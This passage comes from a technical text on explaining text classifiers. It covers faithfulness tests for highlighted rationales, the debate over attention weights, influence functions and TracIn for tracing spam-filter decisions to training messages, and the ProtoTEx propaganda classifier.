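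A network's confidence on a fragment may be weak evidence of how it handles the full text. The network is more confident on "did" alone than on the whole question, so "did" is an excellent rationale by the sufficiency test. But nobody would conclude that the network answered the original question because of that word.

Comprehensiveness has the opposite weakness. Imagine a classifier that gives an ordinary favourable review a probability of 0.95, but only 0.55 if its grammar is broken. Deleting almost any few words would lower the probability by 0.40, so even a poor highlight would seem to contain the reasons for the classification.

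One remedy is to delete random words as well and look at the difference. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, showed why this is necessary. They trained BERT classifiers on one collection of reviews and explained their decisions on others. They expected the explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but the scores often rose. Here are the comprehensiveness scores for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1, with words chosen by DeepLift (a method that traces differences in the network's activity back to the input) or at random:

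| Reviews explained | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Short film reviews | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Long film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Random deletion exactly matches DeepLift's apparent improvement on unfamiliar reviews, because the classifier is easier to disturb there. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar texts only if it beats random words, and trusting it more the wider the margin. This comparison removes the part of the drop that any deletion would cause. It doesn't remove every effect of making the text unnatural, since losing "gripping" may damage a sentence differently from losing "the".

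Another option is to replace each missing word with a neutral mask symbol, so that the gap is at least visible. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried both deletion and masking on four small language models and got similar sufficiency scores. This suggests that the method of removal does not affect the result much, but a text full of masks may be just as unfamiliar as one with words deleted.

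### Retraining on texts with the words removed

A more thorough reply is to train a new classifier on texts with the highlighted words removed. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for image classifiers. Since the new classifier has seen such texts in training, a loss of accuracy can't come from the texts being unfamiliar.

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, ran a test of this kind on the rationales of medical specialists. Their classifiers read pathology reports and named the site of a cancer from 69 possibilities. The specialists had marked the phrases that supported the diagnosis, which made up about 4% of a report's words on average. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on three versions of the reports, and tested all of them on full reports:

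| Training text | Accuracy, basic classifier | Accuracy, classifier with attention to phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports without the marked phrases | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Marked phrases only | 80.1% | 78.0% |

Removing the phrases that specialists gave as reasons made almost no difference to accuracy. The loss was somewhat larger on rare cancers than on average. The F1 score that counts every site equally fell from 0.567 to 0.553 for the basic classifier and from 0.597 to 0.579 for the other. Metzner and colleagues conclude that classifiers use a broad range of information in the reports, possibly including accidental patterns in the data.

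These figures do not show that the classifier trained on full reports ignored the marked phrases. Suppose "click" and "free" always appear together in spam, and a filter uses only "click". If someone deletes "click" from every message and trains a new filter, the new one will use "free" and be just as accurate. This result would make "click" look unimportant, although the original filter used nothing else. Retraining measures which information the texts contain, and reveals little about how the original classifier used it.

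Another reply is to prepare the classifier in advance. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) randomly mask words in some of the training texts, so that the classifier learns to handle texts with missing words. They can then test it by masking words, without retraining it. This seems the best of the replies, but it requires control over the training. Anyone who wants to explain a classifier already in use, or one that belongs to another company, would have to replace it first.

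### What sufficiency measures

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency is a good guide to the value of human rationales. They expected that if the marked words alone were enough for a model, it would also classify the full text well, but they often found the opposite. A BERT model that had learned from the marks to recognise arguments on new topics was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the largest drops when it saw only the marked words than on the tenth with the smallest. The newer ModernBERT showed little or no such difference.

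Part of this pattern probably arises because Kamp and colleagues measured the drop in the probability of the *correct* class. If a model gives that class a probability of 0.10 on the full text, the drop can be at most 0.10, but if it gives 0.95, the drop can be as large as 0.95. The largest drops therefore occur mostly in texts that the model classified correctly, regardless of how well the words were highlighted.

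They conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the words outside the rationale, and they suggest calling it contextual impact. A score near zero shows only that those words make little net difference. It could hide strong evidence on both sides that cancels out, much as the toy spam filter's rationale left out the word "invoice".

### The dispute over attention weights

Many neural classifiers contain a mechanism called attention. It gives each word's position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the numbers that represent the words. This seems to provide a keyword explanation without running the classifier again, since a program can highlight the words with the largest weights.

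The network usually combines information from different words before it weights them. By the time it assigns a weight to the position of "film", the numbers at that position may also carry information from "gripping" next to it. DeYoung and colleagues give this as the likely reason why attention weights are not faithful explanations in general.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the attention weights in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The weights mostly agreed only weakly with two other measures of importance, which were how sensitive the output was to each word and how much it changed when they left the word out. They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output, and for many texts they searched for and found a very different set of weights that gave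 almost the same prediction. They argued that if highlights on quite different words go with the same prediction, neither set of highlights can be *the* explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A decision can have more than one valid explanation, they said, so finding another set of weights doesn't discredit the original. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, though no trained network had produced them. They ran several experiments of their own:

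- They gave every word the same weight and retrained. On some datasets, accuracy hardly suffered, so attention had contributed little there and its weights could not explain much.
- They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This was possible to some degree, but harder than changing the weights for one text at a time.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. The original weights helped it more than the artificial ones did, which suggests that the original network had learned something real about which words matter.

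The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a highlight based on attention is not necessarily the only possible one, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that it can still contain useful information. A reader cannot tell from either result whether the highlight on a particular text is faithful.

Chrysostomou and Aletras later compared plain attention weights with scaled ones, which they multiplied by the gradient, a measure of how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly. These are the comprehensiveness scores:

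| Classifier's training reviews | Reviews explained | Random words | Plain attention | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | The same kind | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Yelp | The same kind | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Musical instruments | The same kind | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Musical instruments | Groceries | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Plain attention does clearly better than chance on the long film reviews, no better than chance on reviews of musical instruments, and worse than chance on grocery reviews with the same classifier. Attention scaled by the gradient beat random words and all the other methods on every collection tested. A large attention weight shows that the network used a lot of what was at that position, and the gradient adds whether this affected the answer. However, all of these scores come from deleting words, so they have the same problems as other deletion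 tests.

### One classifier, different passages

Kamp and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanation methods tend to disagree about the same text. The methods also disagreed on the legal documents. When each method could show only one 50-word snippet, the snippet score and the removal score found the lawyer's passage about equally often, in 33.5% and 33.2% of documents, but not always in the same ones. Of the documents where at least one of the two found the passage, both found it in only 59%, so both succeeded in about 25% of all the documents and at least one in about 42%. For the snippet score and the keyword score, that overlap was only 24%.

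This is surprising, because all three scores came from a single linear classifier. In the toy spam filter, which adds up points, the snippet score and the removal score would always rank snippets in the same order, since removing the snippet with the most points lowers the total the most. Mahoney and colleagues adjusted their classifier's word frequencies in some way, perhaps for the length of the text, and this may be enough to change the order. In a neural network, the two rankings could differ for many more reasons.

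The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a document may contain two responsive passages and each method may show a different one. Averaging the scores hardly helped. The weighted mix found 34.0% of the passages, while a lawyer who read both snippets would have found 42%.

### Do human reasons make better classifiers?

Marking reasons takes time, so it matters whether a classifier learns more from them than from other data. In the film-review experiments, marked reasons brought gains of two to three percentage points. Metzner and colleagues made a comparison that those experiments lacked, adding to the training set either 96,679 marked phrases, each as a separate short text, or the same number of additional labelled reports. The phrases raised the basic classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, and the reports raised it to 90.3%. The other classifier's accuracy rose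 from 90.0% to 90.4% with the phrases and to 90.8% with the reports.

An additional report contains far more text than a phrase of about 14 words, and someone still has to read and label it, so the two don't take equal effort. Even so, Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. Using only phrases with good sufficiency scores did not help consistently. The phrases led the second classifier to put more attention on the words that specialists had marked, but additional reports had nearly the same effect in one of its two attention mechanisms. Given the dispute over attention, this is better evidence that the highlights became more plausible than that they became more faithful.

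Kamp and colleagues instead used the marks in training, penalising a model when its attention differed from them. Across 14 versions of six classification tasks, this improved the average result in six cases for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. BERT gained most at recognising arguments on topics it had not trained on, where its F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Human reasons may help most where the vocabulary of the training texts is a poor guide, but the other three models did not reliably benefit on the same task.

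Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict both the label and the marked words, and included altered reviews in which the marked words stayed the same. The success rate of strong attacks, which try to change the predicted label with small edits, fell from 96% to 27%. Much of this drop is due to the altered reviews, since they directly train the classifier to keep the same answer when a name or year changes.

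Annotators also differ in how much they mark as reasons, which can affect what a classifier learns. Kamp and colleagues compared training on the words that any annotator had marked with training on only those that all had marked, using a collection of hateful and offensive posts. The larger set, which included words the annotators disagreed on, mostly gave better results. An annotator who marks only the most obvious slur may leave out words that the classifier needs.

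## Spam filtering: tracing a decision to the training messages that shaped it

A highlight on "free" doesn't show where the word's points came from. Someone who doubts a decision may therefore want to know which training messages led to it.

The direct way to measure how a training message affected a decision is to remove it, retrain the filter on the rest, and see how the new filter scores the e-mail in question. Doing this for every training message is called leave-one-out retraining, and it takes one training run per message. At one minute per run, that is almost three days for 4,147 messages and almost two years for a million, though each run on a million messages would probably take much longer than a minute.

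Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, proposed using influence functions to estimate the result without retraining. This older statistical technique measures how a fitted model responds when the weight of one data point changes slightly.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a filter with parameters θ does on message z. In a simple filter, the parameters are the word weights. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that give the lowest average loss R(θ) over all n training messages. The estimate follows in four steps:

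1. Give message z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ). Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n.
2. At the new minimum, which lies at θ̂ + Δ, the gradient (the slope in the direction of each parameter) is zero: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. The old parameters were also at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. For a small move Δ, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. This leaves HΔ + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
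4. Set ε to −1/n, and multiply the move by the gradient of the loss on the e-mail in question, z<sub>test</sub>:

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z<sub>test</sub>)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The first factor is how much the test e-mail's loss depends on each parameter, and the last is the pull that z exerts on the parameters. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training messages. If hundreds of other messages determine the weight of "free", removing one message with that word hardly changes the weight.

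A model with many parameters has a Hessian too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, which they need to do only once per test e-mail. Each training message then requires one more multiplication. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has only one minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

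### A typical message and a mislabelled one

In logistic regression, the gradients have a simple form. Call the residual of a message 1 minus the probability that the filter gives to the message's label. A filter that gives a spam message a 0.6 probability of being spam has a residual of 0.4. If each word counts once, and the Hessian is set to the identity matrix to keep the arithmetic simple, the size of a training message's influence is

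number of shared words × residual of the test e-mail × residual of the training message.

The sign is positive if the two messages have the same label and negative if they don't. For a test spam with a residual of 0.4, two training messages might compare as follows:

| Training message | Shared words | Residual | Influence | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, labelled as spam | 3 | 0.05 | 3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.06 | The filter is less sure that the e-mail is spam |
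| Spam, wrongly labelled as honest mail | 2 | 0.8 | −(2 × 0.4 × 0.8) = −0.64 | The filter is more sure |

The mislabelled message has more than ten times the influence of the ordinary spam message, although it shares fewer words with the e-mail. The filter already classifies the ordinary message almost perfectly, so that message has little effect on the weights. The most influential message is therefore not the most typical one, and here it counted against the decision.

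Both effects are tiny, and no single message determined the filter's decision. The estimate has to be divided by the number of training messages, 4,000, so removing the mislabelled message would lower the loss on this e-mail by 0.00016, from about 0.51.

Setting the Hessian to the identity also makes the sign of a message's influence depend only on the labels, so every correctly labelled spam that shares a word with the e-mail seems to help, whether or not it does. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out for a classifier of the digits 1 and 7, every training image of a 7 seemed to help it recognise a 7, although many actually made it less sure.

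A training spam can lower a test e-mail's spam score when the two messages contain different words that usually occur together. Suppose the test e-mail contains "free" without "click", and the training spam contains "click" without "free". The training spam raises the weight of "click". Messages with both words then need less weight on "free" to be classified as spam, so the weight of "free" falls, and the test e-mail's score falls with it. If the Hessian has 0.02 for each word and 0.01 for the pair, its inverse gives this training spam a value of −33, while the simple formula, which counts shared words, gives it 0. A training spam with only "free" would get +67. Because the harmful message is correctly labeled and shares no words with the test e-mail, neither a reader nor a search engine would be likely to pick it out.

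### Finding flipped labels in the Enron mail

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on Enron1, a collection of real e-mails split into 4,147 training messages and 1,035 test messages. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training messages and trained a logistic regression on bags of words. They then simulated a person who checks training messages one by one and corrects any wrong labels.

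The person has time to check only some of the messages, so the order matters. Koh and Liang ranked them by self-influence, the influence of a message on its own loss. It estimates how badly the filter would do on a message if it had not been trained on that message. They compared this ranking with ranking by training loss, highest first, and with a random order. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels.

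Checking messages in order of self-influence found more of the flipped labels than checking the same number by training loss or at random, and test accuracy recovered sooner. Koh and Liang plot the share of errors found but don't give percentages. Checking a random 20% of messages finds about 20% of the errors. Self-influence can reveal errors that training loss misses, because a filter can partly fit a wrong label by adjusting the weights of rare words. The message then has a low loss, but its self-influence can still be high because few other messages constrain those weights.

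This is good evidence that influence functions help clean a training set, but weaker evidence that they can explain a decision, since self-influence never relates a training message to a different e-mail.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that, though it used hospital records instead of text. They removed 20 children from a training set of about 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. The classifier then wrongly predicted readmission for many children. For one such child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Looking at the classifier's weights did not reveal the problem. Fourteen of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child, so a list of top-weighted features would probably have missed the cause that the influential examples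 revealed.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The neural network BERT violates both assumptions of the derivation. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov tested whether the estimates still work for BERT. They trained two classifiers on 10,000 examples each, one to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive and the other to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

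For each test text, they removed a tenth of the training texts, retrained, and measured the change in the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The figures are averages over five random starts:

| Training texts removed | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% that most supported the answer | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| The 10% that most opposed it | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| The 10% with the least influence | −1.30% | +1.01% |
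| A random 10% | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The supporting texts mattered more than random ones, so the scores contain information about BERT. But the test removes 1,000 texts at a time, so it can't establish that the top three or four, which are all a person would read, are the ones that mattered most. It also doesn't include a comparison with removing the 1,000 most similar texts.

Han and colleagues also compared the influential examples with keyword explanations. The two largely matched for film reviews, where training texts that contained the test sentence's most important word had more influence than others, but not for sentence pairs. In one case, the classifier correctly classified "The secretary encouraged the manager" as following from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training example that most supported this decision was a pair in which both sentences were "Because you're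 having fun". Its topic is unrelated, but like the other top examples, it has many words that occur in both sentences.

This suggests that the classifier was using word overlap, a spurious cue, instead of identifying who encouraged whom. A keyword list can't show such a cue, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and not a word in either. The influential examples can reveal it only if someone looks at them and guesses what they have in common.

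To check such a guess, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence against its share of overlapping words and fitted a curve. The curve bends upwards if overlap is common among both the most supporting and the most opposing pairs. For test pairs designed to have complete overlap, the bend averaged about 3.3 (in thousandths), whether or not the classifier predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. For 50 ordinary pairs, it was 0.65. When they inserted "not" into the second sentence of some of the designed pairs, the bend for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the bend for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. They caution that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the classifier used it.

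Scoring 10,000 training texts for a single test text took about 10 minutes on one graphics card, even though Han and colleagues had trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers and the output layer.

### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that does not use the Hessian. TracIn scores each training text by how much the loss on the test text fell each time the network was trained on it. In an idealised version, where the network is trained on one text at a time, these scores add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

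Recording every step would be impractical, so TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the network that developers commonly save during training. With w<sub>i</sub> as the parameters at checkpoint i and η<sub>i</sub> as the size of the training steps around it, the influence of z on z<sub>test</sub> is

Σ<sub>i</sub> η<sub>i</sub> · ∇L(w<sub>i</sub>, z) · ∇L(w<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>test</sub>).

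For the spam filter, each term is the product from the table above multiplied by the step size, because leaving out the Hessian is the same as setting it to the identity. Earlier checkpoints now count too. At the start of training, all weights are zero and every message has a residual of 0.5, so the ordinary spam scores 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the mislabelled one scores −0.50. If the first and last checkpoints count equally, the totals are 0.81 and −1.14. The mislabelled message then has 1.4 times as much influence as the ordinary spam, compared with more than ten times as much with the last checkpoint alone. The choice of checkpoints can therefore change which message ranks first. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

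In a collection of small photographs where 10% of the labels were wrong, TracIn ranked more than 80% of the errors in the first fifth of its list, while influence functions ranked less than 50% there. Garima and colleagues computed both rankings using only the network's last layer, so the comparison may not hold for the full methods.

They also applied TracIn to a classifier trained on 560,000 short descriptions to sort their subjects into 14 classes. It correctly classified Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, as an office holder. The training texts that pushed it most strongly away from this answer were about a Polish poet, an American pop singer and an Irish musician, all labelled as artists. The first two were also politicians, and the third was a politician's son. These examples show where the training data associated artists with politics.

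Garima and colleagues first removed training texts that the classifier got wrong, because such texts have large gradients and rank as influential for many test texts. The mislabelled message in the worked example would likewise score high for almost any spam that shares words with it. It may be the most useful message for someone who wants to repair the filter, but it does little to explain why the filter flagged this e-mail instead of another.

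TracIn also treats copies differently from leave-one-out retraining. If a spammer's message appears 50 times in the training set, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives all 50 low scores. TracIn gives each copy credit because the filter learned from each, which seems better for bulk mail. But TracIn's scores describe only one training run, so a message can score highly even if the filter would have learned the same thing from other messages without it.

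The practical version is a further approximation. The idealised version assumes that the model learns from one text at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic because it would make training far too slow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

### Estimates that fail in deep networks

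Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining on networks of increasing size. For a very small network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening a small network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

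On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 most influential training images. The estimates were often worse for other test images and for less influential training images. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

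These experiments all used images or tables of measurements, so they don't directly contradict Han and colleagues' results on text. Han and colleagues also used an easier test, because an estimate of the average effect of 1,000 texts can be right even when the ranking of those texts is mostly wrong.

The ImageNet result partly reflects a problem with the retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on *all* the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues likewise examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

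### Making the network forget one example

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are mostly accurate, but for a different question. They traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

- Retraining from scratch can lead to a quite different network, while influence functions only consider changes close to the existing one.
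- To make the Hessian invertible, users add a damping term, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the existing parameters.
- Training usually stops before the minimum, so a retrained network also changes because it has trained for longer.
- The estimate replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three caused most of the mismatch in every neural network Bae and colleagues tried. Only the last two are errors in the calculation, and they were much smaller. The researchers therefore describe a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. To reduce the influence of one training example, it starts from the trained network and raises the loss on that example, while penalising changes in the network's other predictions and in its parameters.

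These are the correlations (Pearson's) between influence estimates and three ways of measuring the true effect, on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained network | Forgetting one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

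Bae and colleagues removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so the values are rough. Random examples also have little influence, which makes the retraining columns look worse than they would for examples at the top of the list. The contrast with the last column is still too large to be due to chance. For logistic regression, all five sources of mismatch were small, so an ordinary spam filter doesn't have this problem.

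The reply supports using influence functions to find wrong labels, which doesn't require knowing what retraining would do. It is less help to someone who wants to contest a decision. If they ask whether a neural filter would have blocked an e-mail had a certain message never been in the training set, they are asking about retraining, and the first two columns suggest that the estimate is a poor guide to what retraining would do.

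### Messages that matter only together

One message rarely changes a decision, so it is often more useful to ask about a group, such as all the copies of a spam message or all the messages one user labelled. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that a sum can't capture interactions among the members.

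The sum can be far too low. Suppose "jackpot" appears only in k copies of one spam message, and training chooses the word's weight w to minimise k(w − 1)² + w², where the w² penalty pulls the weight towards 0. The best weight is k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 for four copies. The influence formula estimates that removing one copy lowers the weight by 0.04, close to the true drop of 0.05. Summing the estimates for all four copies gives 0.16, but removing them all lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0, a drop five times as large. Each estimate is small because it measures the effect of removing one copy while the other three remain.

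Koh, Ang and colleagues found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that the sums are still useful for ranking groups. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including Enron spam, and removed groups that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training set. They chose many groups whose members were alike, to make the estimates as bad as possible. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. They also constructed counterexamples showing that this pattern need not hold in general, and they could not fully explain why it held on real data.

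*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses influence functions to look for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a decision. This is the training-set counterpart of SEDC, which looks for the fewest words whose removal would flip it. For simple text classifiers, the paper's approximations often found fairly small sets. Yang and colleagues suggest that a person could contest a decision by showing that the texts in the set are mislabeled or irrelevant. A decision that depends on a handful of training texts also deserves less confidence. Unlike a single score, such a set can be checked by retraining the classifier once without it.

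### Tracing the answers of language models

Large language models can also classify text, for example by labelling posts as toxic. Tracing their answers to training texts requires the texts and usually the model's gradients, so a customer who sees only a commercial model's output can't do it. For researchers with access, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adapted influence functions to these models, using Bae and colleagues' version of the question.

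Later work has mostly evaluated the resulting scores. *DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that compares attribution methods on several tasks, including filtering toxic or biased texts out of the training data. It also includes methods that only search for texts with similar words. That comparison is necessary because earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by the words they share with a query, beat gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others. In a 2021 comparison on text classification, simple similarity measures did as well as influence functions.

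These results don't prove that influence is just similarity. Some of the benchmarks measure how often a method retrieves a text known to support the answer, and such a text naturally resembles the question. A method would score no higher on these benchmarks for finding a mislabelled message that pushed the model toward a different answer. Still, anyone who offers gradient-based scores as an explanation should show that they do better than a search engine, which needs far less computation.

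*Under the Influence* (2026) proposes a more direct test. It trains two models, one with the training texts that have a certain property and one without them. If only the first model shows the property, the property must have come from those texts, and a good tracing method should rank them near the top. The test addresses a weakness of earlier studies, in which a text could score high because of some other feature that tends to accompany the property.

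Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, which adds further uncertainty. *f-INE* (2025) therefore measures influence with a statistical hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness. One of its experiments uses a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on data with planted biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion, and measures each training text's influence on the sentiment of the model's answers.

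Methods also define influence differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method whose results support the claim they want to make, much as a provider can cherry-pick counterfactual explanations.

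## Propaganda detection: explaining by typical or similar training examples

Finding training texts that resemble a new text takes much less computation than estimating which training texts influenced a classifier's decision, but the resemblance may have nothing to do with that decision. ProtoTEx, a propaganda classifier, is meant to avoid this problem by basing its decisions on resemblance. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained and tested it on 21,230 sentences from news articles. About 35% of the sentences contained propaganda, such as name-calling, exaggeration or loaded language.

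### Learning the prototypes

ProtoTEx compares each sentence with 20 prototypes, 19 for propaganda and one for everything else. Each prototype is a list of numbers rather than a text. The encoder, a pretrained language model called BART-large, turns the sentence into the same kind of list, so ProtoTEx can measure its distance from each prototype.

The prototypes start out random. Training then lowers the classification error together with two other costs, where x<sub>i</sub> is the encoded form of training sentence i and p<sub>j</sub> is prototype j:

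L<sub>1</sub> = average over all prototypes of min<sub>i</sub> ‖p<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>‖²

L<sub>2</sub> = average over all training sentences of min<sub>j</sub> ‖x<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>‖²

L<sub>1</sub> is small if every prototype is close to some training sentence. This could happen with all the prototypes near the same sentence, so L<sub>2</sub> also requires every sentence to be close to some prototype. Training alternates between two steps. The first moves the prototypes towards the sentences. The second keeps the prototypes fixed and updates the encoder and the final layer, which moves the sentences towards their nearest prototypes and separates the classes.

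The prototypes can still bunch together. When Das and colleagues took the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes, they got only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100. Rescaling the distances raised this to 88.

### From distances to a class

To classify a new sentence, ProtoTEx measures its squared distance to all 20 prototypes. Each class has a weight for each prototype, and the class's score is the sum of the weighted distances. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

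Here is a small example with three prototypes and no rescaling. The names are only for convenience, since real prototypes have none:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Weight for "propaganda" | Weight for "no propaganda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Casting doubt | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The scores are −1.5 for propaganda and −2.5 for no propaganda, so the probability of propaganda is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73.

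ProtoTEx explains its decision by ranking the prototypes by how close they are to the input sentence and showing the training sentences nearest to the top-ranked ones. For a sentence about a scandal that "set off a feeding frenzy", it retrieved one that calls an investigation a "witch hunt", one that casts doubt on the FBI and one about a "Muslim spy ring". The loaded phrases in the paper's table of examples were highlighted by Das and colleagues, not by ProtoTEx.

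They call such explanations faithful by design because the classifier computes its decision directly from the distances. The full set of distances is faithful in this sense, but the explanation leaves most of them out. Suppose the sentence in the table were 2.5 from the "everything else" prototype instead of 5. The score for no propaganda would rise to −1.25, and the decision would change to no propaganda. The two nearest prototypes would still be name-calling and doubt, so an explanation with two examples would show the same ones for both decisions.

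The classifier compares the new sentence with a prototype, not with the "witch hunt" sentence, which happens to be near that prototype. If both sentences are at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype but on opposite sides, the squared distance between them is 4. The explanation also does not establish that the retrieved sentence was an influential training example.

### A class with nothing in common

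Sentences without propaganda have little else in common. Without a prototype for this class, a classifier could recognise such a sentence only by its distance from all the propaganda prototypes. ProtoTEx gives the class a single prototype, and training gathers the sentences around it.

These are the F1 scores, with the average taken over both classes:

| Classifier | Propaganda | Average |
|---|---|---|
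| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Vote of the nearest training sentences, using BART-large | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Prototypes for propaganda only, simpler training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

ProtoTEx is practically as accurate as the ordinary classifier built on the same encoder. The extra prototype seems to help a lot, but the version without it also lacked the alternating training, so the table doesn't separate the two effects.

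The single prototype is less useful for explanations because every ordinary sentence gets the same training example, the one nearest the prototype, and that example can only show what non-propaganda looks like.

### What readers did with the examples

Das and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether sentences contained propaganda, and collected 540 responses about 20 sentences. The workers knew that ProtoTEx had misclassified half of the sentences. Some saw five training sentences, one for each of the five prototypes that had most influenced ProtoTEx's decision.

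Workers who saw no examples were right 59% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw five random training sentences. Workers who saw ProtoTEx's examples did better than those who saw random ones but worse than those who saw none. The researchers then resampled the responses to estimate how often workers who saw both the examples and the classifier's decision would be right with a better or worse classifier. The estimates were 67% if the classifier were 75% accurate, 84% if it were always right and 26% if it were always wrong.

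According to the paper's abstract, the explanations help non-experts recognise propaganda, but this holds only if the classifier is usually right. Even then, the benefit may come from seeing the classifier's decisions rather than the examples, since no group saw the decisions without the examples. Someone who copied the decisions of a perfect classifier would have scored 100%.

The choice of examples may also have misled the workers. Only one prototype represents ordinary sentences, so at least four of the five examples must have represented propaganda prototypes, even when ProtoTEx had found no propaganda. A worker could easily have taken these as a hint that the sentence contained propaganda.

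In a second task, workers had to predict the classifier's decision from the examples. They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones, compared with 40% expected from guessing.

### Letting the nearest training texts vote

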